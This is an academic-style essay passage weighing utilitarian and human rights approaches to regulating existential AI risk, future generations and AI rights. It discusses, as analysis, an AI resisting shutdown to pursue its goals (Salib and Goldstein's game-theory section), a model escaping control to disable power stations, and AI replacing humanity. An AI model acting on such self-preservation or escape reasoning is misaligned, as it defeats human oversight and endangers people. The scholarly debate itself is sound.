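A utilitarian can answer that unforeseeable effects cancel out in expectation. Sparing the woman was as likely to prevent a future tyrant as to produce one, so the bandit should have decided by what he could foresee. In "Cluelessness" (2016), Hilary Greaves accepts this answer for simple cases. But she argues that it fails in cases of what she calls complex cluelessness, where there are specific reasons to expect large effects in opposite directions and nobody knows how to weigh them. For example, a charity that saves children from malaria may change the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this would be good and that it would be bad.

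Reasonable people can easily disagree about whether a rule on AI would make people safer. A limit on training might give researchers time to make AI safe, or it might move the work to a country that takes less care. Suppose the risk of extinction is 1% without the limit, 0.5% if the limit works and 1.5% if the work moves abroad. One official could reasonably be 60% confident that the limit will work, and should then expect a benefit of $3.4 trillion for Americans, before subtracting the cost of the rule. Another could reasonably be only 40% confident, and should then expect a loss of $3.4 trillion, before counting that cost.

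Lenman thought this was a reason to give up consequentialism, the wider family of theories that judge acts only by their consequences. Someone who believes in duties can say that the bandit was right to spare the woman because killing her would have been murder. This is an advantage when a government is deciding whether to kill or torture somebody. It helps less with a limit on AI training, because the limit is meant to protect people's lives, and a state that makes extinction more likely has not done that, however good its intentions.

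Utilitarians can reduce the problem by choosing measures that are less likely to backfire. For instance, requiring AI companies to report dangerous failures will drive little research abroad and will give officials information that improves their next decision. Such measures may be too weak to prevent a disaster on their own.

### Whether every risk violates a right

Uncertainty is also a problem for human rights standards. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) note that experts disagree about the probability that AI will cause extinction but generally accept that it is not zero. They argue that states must act anyway, based on the right to life and the precautionary principle, which holds that lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against serious or irreversible harm. But if any chance of death violated the right to life, almost every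 activity would be forbidden, including opening a new hospital ward.

Vöneky cites Nozick for the idea that a duty not to harm people can be extended to a duty not to increase their risk of harm. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick considered a threshold for expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. An act would violate someone's rights if its expected harm to that person was above the threshold.

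It is difficult to decide how much expected harm an action must impose on someone before it violates their rights. Stealing a single penny violates the owner's property rights, so the threshold can be no higher than a penny's worth of harm. If a death counts as a loss of $10 million, or a billion pennies, exposing someone to a one-in-a-billion chance of death is as bad as the theft. A threshold that low would forbid much of ordinary life, but with a higher one, petty theft would no longer violate anyone's rights. Nozick could have treated certain and uncertain harms differently, but he would have needed a reason.

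Frank Jackson and Michael Smith found another problem with thresholds in "Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty" (2006). A skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. Shooting him is justified defence if he is doing it on purpose, but if he has no idea, he is innocent, and an absolutist believes killing the innocent is always wrong. Nobody can be sure which is true. An absolutist who refuses to take any risk of killing an innocent person could hardly ever defend anyone, so she might permit the shot when the probability of innocence is below, say, 5%.

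Now suppose there are two skiers on separate slopes, each threatening ten different people, and each with a 4% chance of being innocent. The absolutist may shoot the first and may shoot the second. But the probability that at least one of them is innocent is

1 − 0.96 × 0.96 = 7.84%,

which is above 5%, so she may not shoot both. It makes no sense to permit each of two acts and forbid doing the two together.

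Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied in 2008 that rights belong to individuals, so whether the shot wrongs this particular skier does not depend on the risk to the other skier. This is a good reply for the skiers, but it does not help a regulator who approves AI training runs one at a time. If each run carries a 0.8% risk of extinction and the threshold is 1%, every run is permissible on its own, but two runs together expose the same people to a risk of about 1.6%. A regulator would have to limit the total risk that each person bears and decide which companies may impose it.

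Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill take the problem furthest in "The Paralysis Argument" (2021), which turns cluelessness against people who believe in constraints on doing harm:

1. It is worse to harm someone than to fail to help someone to the same degree.
2. Ordinary acts, such as driving to a shop, change the timing of other people's lives and therefore which children are born. Over the centuries, they cause a great many people to die earlier than they otherwise would have, and a great many to die later.
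3. The harms count for more than the benefits, so they do not cancel out.
4. People should therefore do as little as possible.

Suppose a drive to the shop causes 1,000 early deaths in the distant future and prevents another 1,000. For a utilitarian, the harms and benefits cancel out, so the drive is permissible. Someone who gives harms twice the weight of benefits counts a net harm equivalent to 1,000 deaths, and so should stay at home.

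Mogensen and MacAskill do not recommend staying at home. They think the most promising way to avoid that conclusion is to accept a demanding duty to improve the long-run future, which could outweigh the harms. A defender of rights may prefer the simpler answer that the drive does not violate anyone's right against having their risk of dying early increased. As far as anyone can tell, the drive is as likely to help any particular person as to hurt them. This answer does not excuse training dangerous AI, because its developers can foresee that it may kill people.

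### Fair exposure to risk

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson avoids a fixed threshold. He proposed in 2003 that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risks by other people, but that this right can be overridden if the risk is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another, but nearly everyone gains from cars, including pedestrians who need food deliveries and ambulances. A factory that poisons its neighbours to enrich owners who live far away fails the test, even if the owners gain more than the neighbours lose.

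Hansson's test fits AI better than a ban on all risk would. Developers and governments would have to explain what each person gets in return for the danger. An elderly patient in a rich country might reasonably accept some risk for the sake of new medicine. A farmer in a country where nobody can afford the medicine bears the same risk of extinction and gets much less. Under Hansson's test, the patient's large gain could not make up for the farmer's loss, whereas in a utilitarian total it could. A government could answer the farmer's complaint by reducing the danger or by making the benefits of AI more widely available.

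Hansson's test still requires estimates. To know whether AI works to the farmer's advantage, someone has to judge how likely it is to kill her and how much it will improve her life. But officials have to use these estimates to compare risks and benefits for each person or group before adding anything up.

Bajgar and Horenovsky reply more practically that the law attaches finite penalties to violations. An AI system designed to respect rights could treat a possible violation as a large but finite penalty in an expected-value calculation. Unlike an absolute ban on harm, a finite penalty lets an automated ambulance drive to a patient despite a remote chance of hitting someone.

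A large enough reward can outweigh any finite penalty. Penalties also work poorly for companies that risk causing human extinction, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. For a company worth $1 trillion, a 1% chance of liability is an expected loss of at most $10 billion. At $10 million per life, a 1% risk of extinction is an expected loss of $34 trillion for Americans alone. After an extinction, there would be no court to impose the penalty and nobody to receive the money. Liability can make companies more careful about accidents that people survive, but a government that wants to prevent extinction has to act beforehand.

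### Proportionality without reliable numbers

Vöneky's own standard also requires judgements about probability. Suppose a government limits the size of AI training runs and a company challenges the limit in court. The government can show that protecting life is a legitimate aim without estimating anything. To show that the limit is suitable, it needs evidence that the limit reduces the danger and does not just move it abroad. To show that the limit is necessary, it has to compare it with milder measures, such as independent safety tests. Finally, it has to weigh the remaining reduction in risk against the loss to research.

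Vöneky accepts this, even for risks whose probability is low or unknown. If the consequences of AI were completely unpredictable, neither her test nor the utilitarian one would work.

A human rights standard can often work with less information than a utilitarian one. A court can see that a two-year limit on a few very large training runs is a mild restriction, and that a ban on all computer science would be a severe one, without putting a dollar value on research or human lives. Sometimes it only has to rank two measures. If safety tests would reduce the danger at least as much as a ban, the ban is unnecessary, whether the original risk was 0.1% or 10%. A utilitarian can make the same comparison, but also has to decide whether the tests do more good than harm.

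Human rights law also guides officials when the evidence is inconclusive. Its burden of proof favours researchers when nobody knows how likely the harm is, which could be disastrous if the danger is real. The duty to protect life has the opposite effect, since residents can ask the government to justify doing nothing. Together, the two duties prevent a government from using uncertainty as an excuse for ignoring researchers or residents, though they do not settle how much caution is right.

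Rights have a clearer advantage when a very uncertain estimate seems to justify treating someone terribly. Suppose officials believe that torturing an engineer would reveal a secret data centre and reduce the risk of extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, that would save 8,000 lives in expectation, so a simple utilitarian calculation supports the torture. But nobody could check whether the true figure is one in a million, one in a billion or zero, and officials who wanted to torture the engineer could always choose a high enough figure. The absolute ban on torture does not depend on the estimate, so a mistaken or dishonest estimate cannot justify breaking it. A rule utilitarian could defend the same ban because officials make such estimates badly. Defenders of rights and rule utilitarians would both have to accept that, if the estimate were correct, obeying the ban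 would leave everyone in slightly more danger.

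## Future people and AI systems as holders of rights or welfare

Vöneky concedes that human rights law, including the right to life, protects individuals and not humanity as such. She found one exception, a clause in the non-binding Cairo Declaration on Human Rights in Islam, which the Organization of the Islamic Conference adopted in 1990. This looks like a serious gap if human rights law is to be the standard for regulating existential risk.

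Vöneky argues that humanity consists of individuals, many of whom have a long time left to live. In many countries, a baby born today can expect to live for more than 70 years. The state's duty to protect the child's life continues into adulthood, so Vöneky concludes that states should consider their human rights duties over 70 years. Her argument does not depend on whether unborn people have rights.

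### The next 70 years

How much this argument covers depends on how soon a catastrophe could happen. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the forecasting group AI Futures Project gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Such AI might not be dangerous, but if it were, most people alive today would live to face the danger. The 2026 expert panel's estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe run to 2100, which is 74 years away and close to the end of Vöneky's period.

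Suppose AI kills everyone in 2036. About 62 million people die each year and about 130 million are born, so by then roughly 7.4 billion of today's 8 billion people would still be alive, along with 1.3 billion born since. About 85% of the victims would be people who already hold human rights today. A government could therefore justify limiting AI training by appealing only to the rights of people alive now.

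The argument is much weaker for later disasters, since a catastrophe in 2150 would kill almost nobody who is alive now. Vöneky's period moves forward with time, so in 2080 the government will owe protection to babies born that year, many of whom will live to 2150. This is enough as long as later governments can still act, but some decisions are irreversible. If a government in the 2030s gave control of its army to AI systems that nobody could ever replace, and those systems turned on the population in 2150, the government of 2080 would have had a duty to protect people but no power to do so. Anyone who condemns the original decision as a violation of rights has to appeal to the rights of people who did not exist in the 2030s.

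### Whether people who do not exist yet can have rights

The obvious objection to treating future people as holders of rights is that a right must belong to somebody. People who will be born in the 22nd century don't exist yet, so they have no rights that a government could violate today.

One reply is that a duty can begin before the right it protects. Suppose a company buries toxic waste in a container that will leak in 150 years and kill a girl who lives nearby. She has no rights when the company buries the waste, but she will have a right to life when the container leaks, and the company can foresee that someone will be in her position. Herrler (2022), in *Human rights and climate risks for future generations*, calls such duties "obligations with advance effect". He assumes that people with human rights will live in the future, that present actions can affect them, and that their basic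 needs, such as food and clean water, will stay much the same. He also cites the philosopher Derek Bell's point that every duty based on human rights applies before the harm it should prevent. A driver has to brake before she hits a pedestrian, and the waste case differs only in how much time passes between the duty and the harm.

The British philosopher Derek Parfit raised a harder problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one of his examples, a country chooses a cheap energy policy that involves burying nuclear waste, although an earthquake might release it centuries later. The policy affects where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. After a few centuries, everyone alive is someone who would never have been born under the safe policy. An earthquake then releases radiation that kills thousands of people at about the age of 40. Until then their lives were well worth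 living. Parfit's reasoning runs as follows:

1. If the country had chosen the safe policy, the victims would never have existed. Other people would have lived instead.
2. Forty good years are not worse for a person than never existing.
3. The cheap policy was therefore not worse for the victims, or for anybody else.

Yet the choice seems wrong. This is the non-identity problem, and it threatens any standard on which an act is wrong only if it makes someone worse off. Rules on AI raise it too, because a two-year pause in training would change which children are born. In the 2036 example, the problem affects many of the 1.3 billion people born after the government's decision, but not the 7.4 billion who were already alive.

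Defenders of rights can answer that violating someone's rights does not always make that person worse off. In a 1986 article, the philosopher James Woodward imagined an airline that refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race. The plane crashes, killing everyone on board. The refusal saved the man's life, but the airline still wronged him. Similarly, the country violated the radiation victims' right not to be killed, even though they owe their existence to its policy. Parfit replied that the victims might be glad to have lived and might therefore waive this right. Some might, but a government cannot ask them in advance and should not assume they all would.

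Woodward's answer is less helpful when future people are worse off but none of their rights have been violated. If a government uses up resources and leaves later generations with adequate but much poorer lives, it is hard to name a right it has violated.

### Rights and duties in law

In February 2023, a group of human rights experts adopted the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations. The Principles define future generations as those that do not yet exist "but will exist and who will inherit the Earth". They require states to impose reasonable restrictions on activities that undermine these generations' rights, including the unsustainable use of natural resources. The restrictions must not nullify the rights of people alive today or disproportionately burden disadvantaged groups.

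The Principles are not binding. Basson, Liebenberg and Wewerinke-Singh (2025) explain in a commentary that the Principles both affirm existing obligations under international law and interpret that law progressively. A lawyer who relies on one of the Principles in court therefore has to show separately that it reflects existing law.

In *Facing the Future* (2024), the German legal scholar Svenja Behrendt argues that no new law is necessary to protect future people. She writes as a legal positivist, so she derives legal duties from enacted law and not from morality. When a legal order recognises a human right, it gives that right to every human being. All holders have equal rank, and each can demand that the others respect the right. Behrendt thinks this relationship includes people who will hold the right later. If the law protects health, for example, it also protects the health of future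 people, even if no statute mentions them.

Behrendt wants to replace the usual approach, in which a state sets itself the goal of caring for future generations and keeps enormous discretion over how to pursue it. Her argument does not establish how much weight future people's interests should have, which she treats as a separate question. It also depends on her theory that only interpreters give a legal text its meaning, and that nobody can check an interpretation against an objectively correct one. This theory explains why courts may recognise duties to future people without waiting for a parliament, but it could equally support a judge who reads the same text as protecting only living people.

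In *Resisting the Allure of Future Generations' "Rights"*, the constitutional lawyer Luísa Cristina Pinto e Netto (2026) seeks to protect future people without giving them rights. She objects that nobody has defined future generations clearly enough for a court. Lawyers disagree about whether the term includes today's children, and people born in ten years may have interests that conflict with those of people born in 300 years. A judge who has to balance competing rights needs to know who holds them and what they contain. Pinto e Netto also worries that talk of generations hides inequality within them, since a child born in Sweden in 2060 may have little in common with one born in Guinea that year.

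Pinto e Netto's alternative draws on the German legal theorist Robert Alexy. A legal right has a holder, someone who must respect it, and something the holder is entitled to. But a constitution can also give the state a duty that the state owes to nobody in particular. She calls this the objective side of fundamental rights, and argues that it already requires governments to preserve the conditions in which future people can enjoy their rights. Germany's constitutional court took this approach to future generations in its 2021 climate ruling. She also cites research by Renan Araújo and Leonie Koessler, who found that constitutions that mention future generations usually give the state a duty instead of giving those generations rights.

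Behrendt and Pinto e Netto would both require the government in the army example to consider the people of 2150. They disagree about whether the government owes this duty to those people, which could affect who can sue. Courts in many countries can review a law without hearing from an injured person, so a duty owed to nobody in particular can still be enforced there. Federal courts in the United States generally require claimants to show that they have suffered or will soon suffer an injury themselves, so such a duty would be much harder to enforce. Recognising future people as rights-holders would not automatically solve this problem, because someone would still need permission to sue on their behalf.

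Pinto e Netto acknowledges that her solution also has a drawback. The German jurist Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde warned that when judges enforce general constitutional principles, they take power from elected parliaments. Her solution poses a further difficulty for Vöneky, because the duties she describes come mainly from national constitutions. A government that wants other countries to restrict dangerous AI cannot appeal to its own constitution.

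### Extinction and people who are never born

Extinction would also prevent an enormous number of people from existing. The Maastricht Principles apply only to generations that "will exist", so they do not protect these people. The Principles also rule out any right of an embryo to be born and any obligation to have children, to avoid threatening women's control over their own bodies.

Philosophers who accept that future people have rights often deny that these include a right to come into existence. Pinto e Netto quotes Axel Gosseries, who argues that future people's rights depend on their existing, so they cannot have a right to exist. In their chapter of *Festskrift till Elisabeth Rynning* (2023), edited by Dahlin, Garland and colleagues, the legal philosophers Deryck Beyleveld and Shaun Pattinson similarly hold that we must treat an embryo in ways that will let it exercise its rights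 if it becomes a person capable of choosing and acting, but that it has no right to become one.

The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns examined what this means for extinction in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017). She used T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Finneron-Burns considered four possible reasons why extinction would be wrong:

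1. It would prevent many people from being born.
2. Civilisation and rational life would disappear.
3. People would suffer or die early.
4. People would suffer psychologically from knowing that humanity was ending.

She accepts only the last two. Someone who never exists has no point of view from which to reject a principle, and the loss of civilisation matters in this theory only through its effects on people. An AI system that killed everyone would therefore terribly wrong eight billion people, but not their unborn descendants. If everyone freely decided not to have children and the last generation lived comfortably, extinction might wrong nobody. In practice, the last generation would struggle, because there would be nobody younger to grow food or care for the sick.

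Herrler discusses a 1986 essay in which the American philosopher Michael Sandel argued that nuclear extinction would involve "a loss beyond the loss of lives", which the language of individual rights cannot express. Herrler wonders whether the Universal Declaration's reference to "all members of the human family" could express it, but that phrase is in the preamble and gives courts no rule to apply. A defender of human rights may have to accept that the end of humanity would be bad for reasons beyond any violation of rights. Vöneky's view allows for this because it leaves room for other values.

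### How utilitarians count future people

Utilitarians disagree about whether preventing a happy life is a loss. Total utilitarians add up the welfare of everyone who will ever live, so an extra happy person makes the world better. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone. The philosopher Jan Narveson expressed this idea in 1973 by saying that we should favour making people happy but be neutral about making happy people.

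Parfit showed how much depends on this disagreement by comparing three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a war that kills everyone. With eight billion people alive, the first war kills 7.92 billion and the second kills 80 million more. On a person-affecting view, most of the loss comes from the first 99% of deaths. A total utilitarian who expects the survivors to rebuild thinks the last 1% are far worse, because only those deaths end human history. On Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, the last 80 million deaths would prevent over a million times as many lives as the other 7.92 billion deaths would end.

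Vöneky's 70-year argument leads to much the same ranking of these losses as a person-affecting view. Whether unborn people count is therefore a separate question from whether rights or welfare should come first. A person-affecting utilitarian and a human rights lawyer could both justify a limit on AI training on the grounds that the limit benefits people alive now, while a total utilitarian might support a limit that harmed those people more than it helped them.

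Total utilitarians have no trouble with the non-identity problem. They compare total welfare under the safe policy with total welfare under the cheap one, and it does not matter to them that different people would live under each. But they face another of Parfit's problems, the repugnant conclusion. Suppose one world contains 10 billion people with 80 units of welfare each, for a total of 800 billion. Another contains a trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, with one unit each, for a total of one trillion. A total utilitarian has to prefer the second world because its total is higher.

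Person-affecting utilitarians avoid this conclusion because nobody loses by never being born. However, a strict version of their view justifies the cheap energy policy, since it harms nobody who would have existed anyway. Most defenders therefore modify the view, for instance by counting the suffering of anyone who will actually live, whatever caused them to exist. This is difficult to do consistently, because if the suffering of a person we create counts against creating her, defenders have to explain why her happiness does not count in favour.

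### Surveys on protecting the far future

To test whether concern for distant generations is unusual, the legal scholars Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter surveyed over 500 legal academics at leading universities in the English-speaking world and over 1,000 adults in the United States (*Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?*, Verfassungsblog, 2022). Respondents rated from 0 to 100 how much their country's legal system protects various groups and how much it should.

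Both samples wanted the law to protect people in the far future about two and a half to three times as much as they thought it does now, or roughly as much as they thought it already protects living people. The gap between perceived and desired protection was larger for people in the far future than for any other group, including animals and AI systems, and this pattern held among both liberals and conservatives. Among the academics, 74.5% agreed that there are feasible and predictable ways for law to influence the world at least 100 years from now. When asked about at least 1,000 years from now, 40.9% agreed and a smaller share disagreed.

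Martínez and Winter go too far in describing protection of the long-term future as a democratic mandate, because respondents could rate every group highly without paying for any of them. Someone who rates the far future 80 out of 100 might still vote against a tax to protect it. The surveys also cannot show whether people want to protect future generations' rights or their welfare, because the question defined welfare to include rights, interests and well-being.

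### Whether utilitarians would replace humanity with AI

If AI systems can feel pleasure and pain, utilitarians have to count their welfare too. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest essay published in September, argues that this makes total utilitarianism dangerous:

1. Total utilitarians give equal weight to equal amounts of welfare, whatever kind of being has it.
2. AI systems may turn out to be sentient, and might get far more pleasure than people do from the same energy.
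3. The greatest total welfare would then come from giving AI systems all available resources.
4. If humans were in the way, utilitarians would have reason to accept human extinction.

The argument updates Robert Nozick's example of a "utility monster", a creature that gets so much pleasure from resources that utilitarians would have to give it everything. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discussed such AI systems in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. According to AI Frontiers, they described a compromise in which the AI systems get 99.99% of resources and humans keep 0.01%. The human share could still be large if the resources include other galaxies, but the AI Frontiers essay objects that a utilitarian forced to choose between them and humans would still choose the AI systems.

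The problem remains even if it is uncertain whether AI systems are sentient. Suppose there is a 10% chance that they are, and that sentient ones would get 1,000 times as much welfare from each unit of energy as humans do. Their expected welfare per unit would still be 100 times that of humans. A strict total utilitarian would then have no reason to reserve even 0.01% of the energy for humans, except to keep the peace or to allow for the possibility that utilitarianism is wrong.

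A better utilitarian reply is that there is no hurry. Extinction is permanent, while waiting a century to find out whether AI systems are sentient would take up only one ten-millionth of a billion-year future. Even a small chance of discovering that they feel nothing would justify the delay, so total utilitarians have a strong reason to protect humanity for now. But if researchers established that AI systems are much happier than people, the original argument would apply again.

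Other utilitarians can reject it altogether. On a person-affecting view, people who die to make room for AI systems are harmed, but no one is harmed if those systems are never created. A rule utilitarian can add that a rule allowing engineers to risk everyone's life for a better world would be disastrous, because many engineers would misjudge what is better.

The essay's evidence about actual utilitarians is much weaker than its argument about the theory. It cites an estimate by Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they believe AI would be morally superior. It also lists friendships and marriages between AI company staff and leaders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. These ties do not show that anyone wants to replace humanity, and the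 essay concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction. It warns that they might accept a higher risk of extinction than the public would, for example by freeing AI systems from human control after voters had chosen to limit the systems' power.

Human rights law would forbid killing people to make room for AI systems, however happy the systems were. It offers less protection against a peaceful succession, in which people gradually stop having children and leave the world to AI systems, because nobody's right to life would be violated.

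### Rights for AI systems as a safety measure

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein also worry about competition between humans and AI systems, but they want to reduce it by giving the systems rights. They consider AI that is at least as capable as people and has its own goals. Its owner has a reason to replace it with a system whose goals are closer to the owner's, because a system with 40% overlap is worth much less to the owner than one with 80%. The AI would achieve less of its goals if it were shut down, so it has a reason to resist. This gives people a stronger reason to disable it quickly.

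They model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace to war. In the following invented example, the first number in each cell is the humans' payoff and the second is the AI's:

| | AI stays peaceful | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans stay peaceful | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Humans attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI stays peaceful, humans get 5 by attacking and 3 by not attacking. If the AI attacks, humans get 1 by attacking and 0 by not attacking. The AI faces the same payoffs, so both attack and each gets 1.

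Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening to punish an AI would do little to deter it, because it already expects its owner to shut it down. They also doubt that a right not to be shut down would be enough, because humans could not credibly promise to keep respecting it as the systems became more powerful, and anything the AI gained from it would come at humans' expense. They instead propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. A system could then, for example, trade a cancer drug for computing time, which would benefit both sides.

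Suppose trade adds one point a year to each side's payoff for 20 years. Lasting peace is then worth 23 points to each side, while attacking a peaceful partner is still worth only 5, because it ends the trade. A side that expects peace has no reason to attack first, but a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking (1 point) than by doing nothing (0 points). Trade therefore makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it, because each side still needs some reason to trust the other.

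Humans must also have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that even an AI that is better than people at everything may gain by trading with them. If an hour of its time is worth $1 million in medical research, it should pay a person to do the cleaning. This works only while AI time is scarce. If anyone can run another copy for a few cents an hour, nobody will pay a human cleaner more than that, which is too little to live on. Salib and Goldstein accept that the rights they propose for AI would not solve every problem. They justify those rights by human safety, so their case would fail if trade stopped keeping people safe.

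### Beings that may be agents

Salib and Goldstein leave open whether AI systems matter morally in themselves. Existing human rights law gives them no rights, because its treaties protect human beings. Vöneky regards AI systems as tools and observes that they lack human vulnerability and mortality. Behrendt's theory also makes being human a yes-or-no condition for holding human rights.

Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza challenge this limit in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*. They argue that one being deserves more moral consideration than another only if some relevant difference between them explains why. Some possible AI systems would not differ from humans in any relevant way, so they would deserve similar consideration. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson doesn't think we can discover what AI deserves by reasoning. According to an abstract in ACM Computers & Society,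 she argues that societies construct both their machines and their ethics, and so have to decide what place AI should have. Her view gives legislators a choice that Schwitzgebel and Garza would deny them, because on their view a society that built machines capable of suffering could not make that suffering unimportant by ignoring it.

Beyleveld and Pattinson ask what to do when nobody can tell whether a being qualifies. They start from the American philosopher Alan Gewirth's theory that every agent, meaning a being that can choose purposes and act on them, must respect other agents' rights to what they need in order to act. These needs include life, freedom and enough mental stability to pursue a goal. Beyleveld and Pattinson (2000), in *Precautionary Reason as a Link to Moral Action*, then reason as follows:

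1. I know that I am an agent, but I can only observe how others behave. Any of them might be an automaton without a mind.
2. If I treat an automaton as an agent, I restrict my own freedom unnecessarily but violate nobody's rights.
3. If I treat an agent as an automaton, I may violate its rights.
4. I must therefore treat anything that behaves like an agent as one.

Beings that show only some of the relevant abilities do not have the full rights of agents. They are owed protection in proportion to the probability that they are agents, and when two beings' interests conflict, those of the more probable agent come first. In *Defending Moral Precaution as a Solution to the Problem of Other Minds*, Beyleveld and Pattinson distinguish four levels:

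| Behaviour | Examples | What we owe them |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly like an agent's | Most adults, the androids in *Blade Runner* | Full rights |
| Possibly like an agent's | Young children, dolphins, apes | Strong duties of protection |
| Partly like an agent's | Dogs, plants, computers with some self-regulating functions | Weaker duties of protection |
| Not at all like an agent's | Rocks | Nothing |

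Søren Holm and John Coggon objected that this precaution would require us to treat anything that might conceivably be an agent as if it were one, including a brick. Beyleveld and Pattinson replied that it applies only where we can make sense of a being's interests. Killing an embryo ends its life, whether or not it is an agent, but nobody knows what would be good or bad for a brick. They thought a computer that behaved like KITT, the talking car in the television series *Knight Rider*, would have a serious claim to the highest level.

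AI agents in 2026 already talk more fluently than KITT and carry out long tasks, so this claim no longer applies only to fiction. Developers train them on human writing, which makes their human-like behaviour weaker evidence of a mind than it would be in an animal. But for Beyleveld and Pattinson, behaviour matters because it makes it possible to treat a being as an agent, not because it is ordinary evidence of a mind. In their view, a very good imitation makes this just as possible as a real agent does.

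Beyleveld and Pattinson's argument is most convincing when a mistake would do little harm. Being polite to a machine takes little effort, but if a company runs a million copies of a system, mistakenly granting it rights creates a million false claims to computing power and protection from deletion, which could conflict with the needs of real people. Beyleveld and Pattinson allow for this in part, since they say that precaution must give way to more important requirements of Gewirth's principle. A government could therefore shut down an AI system that threatened people's lives, just as police may stop a dangerous person. But if the system clearly behaved like an agent, nobody could delete a harmless copy merely to save electricity.

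## The argument that the right to life obliges states to reduce existential risk

Vöneky's 70-year argument works only if the state's duty to protect life covers existential risks. In her 2015 project outline, Vöneky left open whether it does when a catastrophe is improbable and nobody can identify a concrete danger. Druzin and colleagues, three law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, argue that the duty covers the risk that AI will cause human extinction. If they are right, a government that leaves the most dangerous AI unregulated is already breaking international law.

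Proponents of this argument turn to law because they think AI developers and governments are in a race. Each might prefer that everyone slow down, but none wants to slow down alone, so a rule that binds them all could help. Human rights law also has courts and committees that already hear complaints. A claimant who relied on the precautionary principle alone might not find an international tribunal with the power to decide the case.

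Their argument has six steps:

1. The ban on arbitrary killing binds states but not private companies.
2. States must also protect people's lives against companies and against threats that no human controls.
3. This duty covers dangers that begin in a state's territory and kill people abroad.
4. It covers grave threats that are uncertain as well as those that are real and immediate.
5. AI is a grave but uncertain threat to life.
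6. States must therefore assess the dangers of AI, license its development and supervise it.

### From the ban on killing to the duty to protect

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights bans arbitrary killing, which includes killing that has no basis in law, is disproportionate or is unnecessary. A government would clearly violate this ban if it built an AI system that wiped out humanity, since no benefit to medicine or national defence could justify the result. A military laboratory therefore has to design its AI to respect the right to life, and its government must reconsider the programme if that proves impossible.

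The argument concerns states' obligations, but private companies develop most of the leading AI models. Under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011), companies should avoid harming people's rights and deal with any harm they cause, but the principles are not legally binding. Druzin and colleagues accept that human rights law does not yet bind companies directly.

The duty to protect fills much of this gap because it applies even when no person is behind the threat. The European Court of Human Rights has applied it to natural disasters, and the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36*, its 2018 guidance on the right to life, includes malaria and tuberculosis among the dangers that states should address. A government therefore could not excuse itself on the grounds that an AI system had escaped its makers' control before it killed anyone.

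The duty also covers people in other countries. Suppose a company in California trains a model that escapes its control and shuts down power stations in Brazil, causing hospital patients to die. According to the committee, states must regulate activities in their territory that have a "direct and reasonably foreseeable impact" on the lives of people elsewhere. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights took a similar view of environmental damage in 2017.

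Some governments may reject this step. Traditionally, a state owes human rights duties abroad only to people over whom it has power or effective control, such as prisoners in a military camp. Northeastern University School of Law's *UN Human Rights Committee Clarifies, Expands Guidance on Right to Life* (2018) explains that the committee arguably widened this rule by asking whether the state controls people's enjoyment of the right to life. American officials have power over the company that endangers Brazilian patients, though not over the patients themselves. The disagreement matters less for extinction, which would also kill everyone in the United States, so the American government's duty to its own population would be reason enough to act.

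A greater difficulty is that the duty to protect is most doubtful in the two countries with the most advanced AI companies. The United States disputes that the covenant imposes this duty, and China has not ratified it. Druzin and colleagues point out that the right to life is also part of customary law, which binds states whatever treaties they have joined. But custom depends on what states do and accept as law, and it is much easier to show that they accept a ban on murder than that they accept a duty to regulate software companies.

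### How certain a threat must be

The older test comes from *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), in which a teacher obsessed with a pupil shot the boy and killed his father. The family argued that the police should have protected them. The European Court of Human Rights held that a state fails in its duty to protect life only if the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to the life of particular people. Human extinction caused by AI fits this test badly, because it threatens everyone and nobody can show that it is about to happen.

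Under the UN Human Rights Committee's broader wording, states must protect people from "reasonably foreseeable threats" and can violate the right to life even if nobody dies. The threat does not have to be imminent. In *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), the committee considered dangers from rising seas that were 10 to 15 years away. Yuval Shany, who led the drafting of the committee's general comment on the right to life, argued that states have to deal with the causes of deaths because intervening at the last minute is too late.

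Druzin and colleagues present this as a move from a narrow test to a broad one, but the two tests may apply to different duties. The police cannot guard everyone who might be in danger, so it is reasonable to require strong evidence before they must guard a particular family. A parliament can regulate reservoirs without knowing whose house would flood. The European Court has required states to regulate dangerous activities such as reservoirs and waste sites in advance, and it still uses the *Osman* test for police protection. The committee cites *Osman* in a footnote to its statement of the duty to protect, so it evidently did not mean to reject the case.

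This reading helps Druzin and colleagues because a lawyer would only have to prove that regulating AI is more like regulating a reservoir than like guarding a family, not that *Osman* is out of date. But the comparison is limited, because courts know from past dam failures what a reservoir can do, while no AI system has ever come close to killing everyone.

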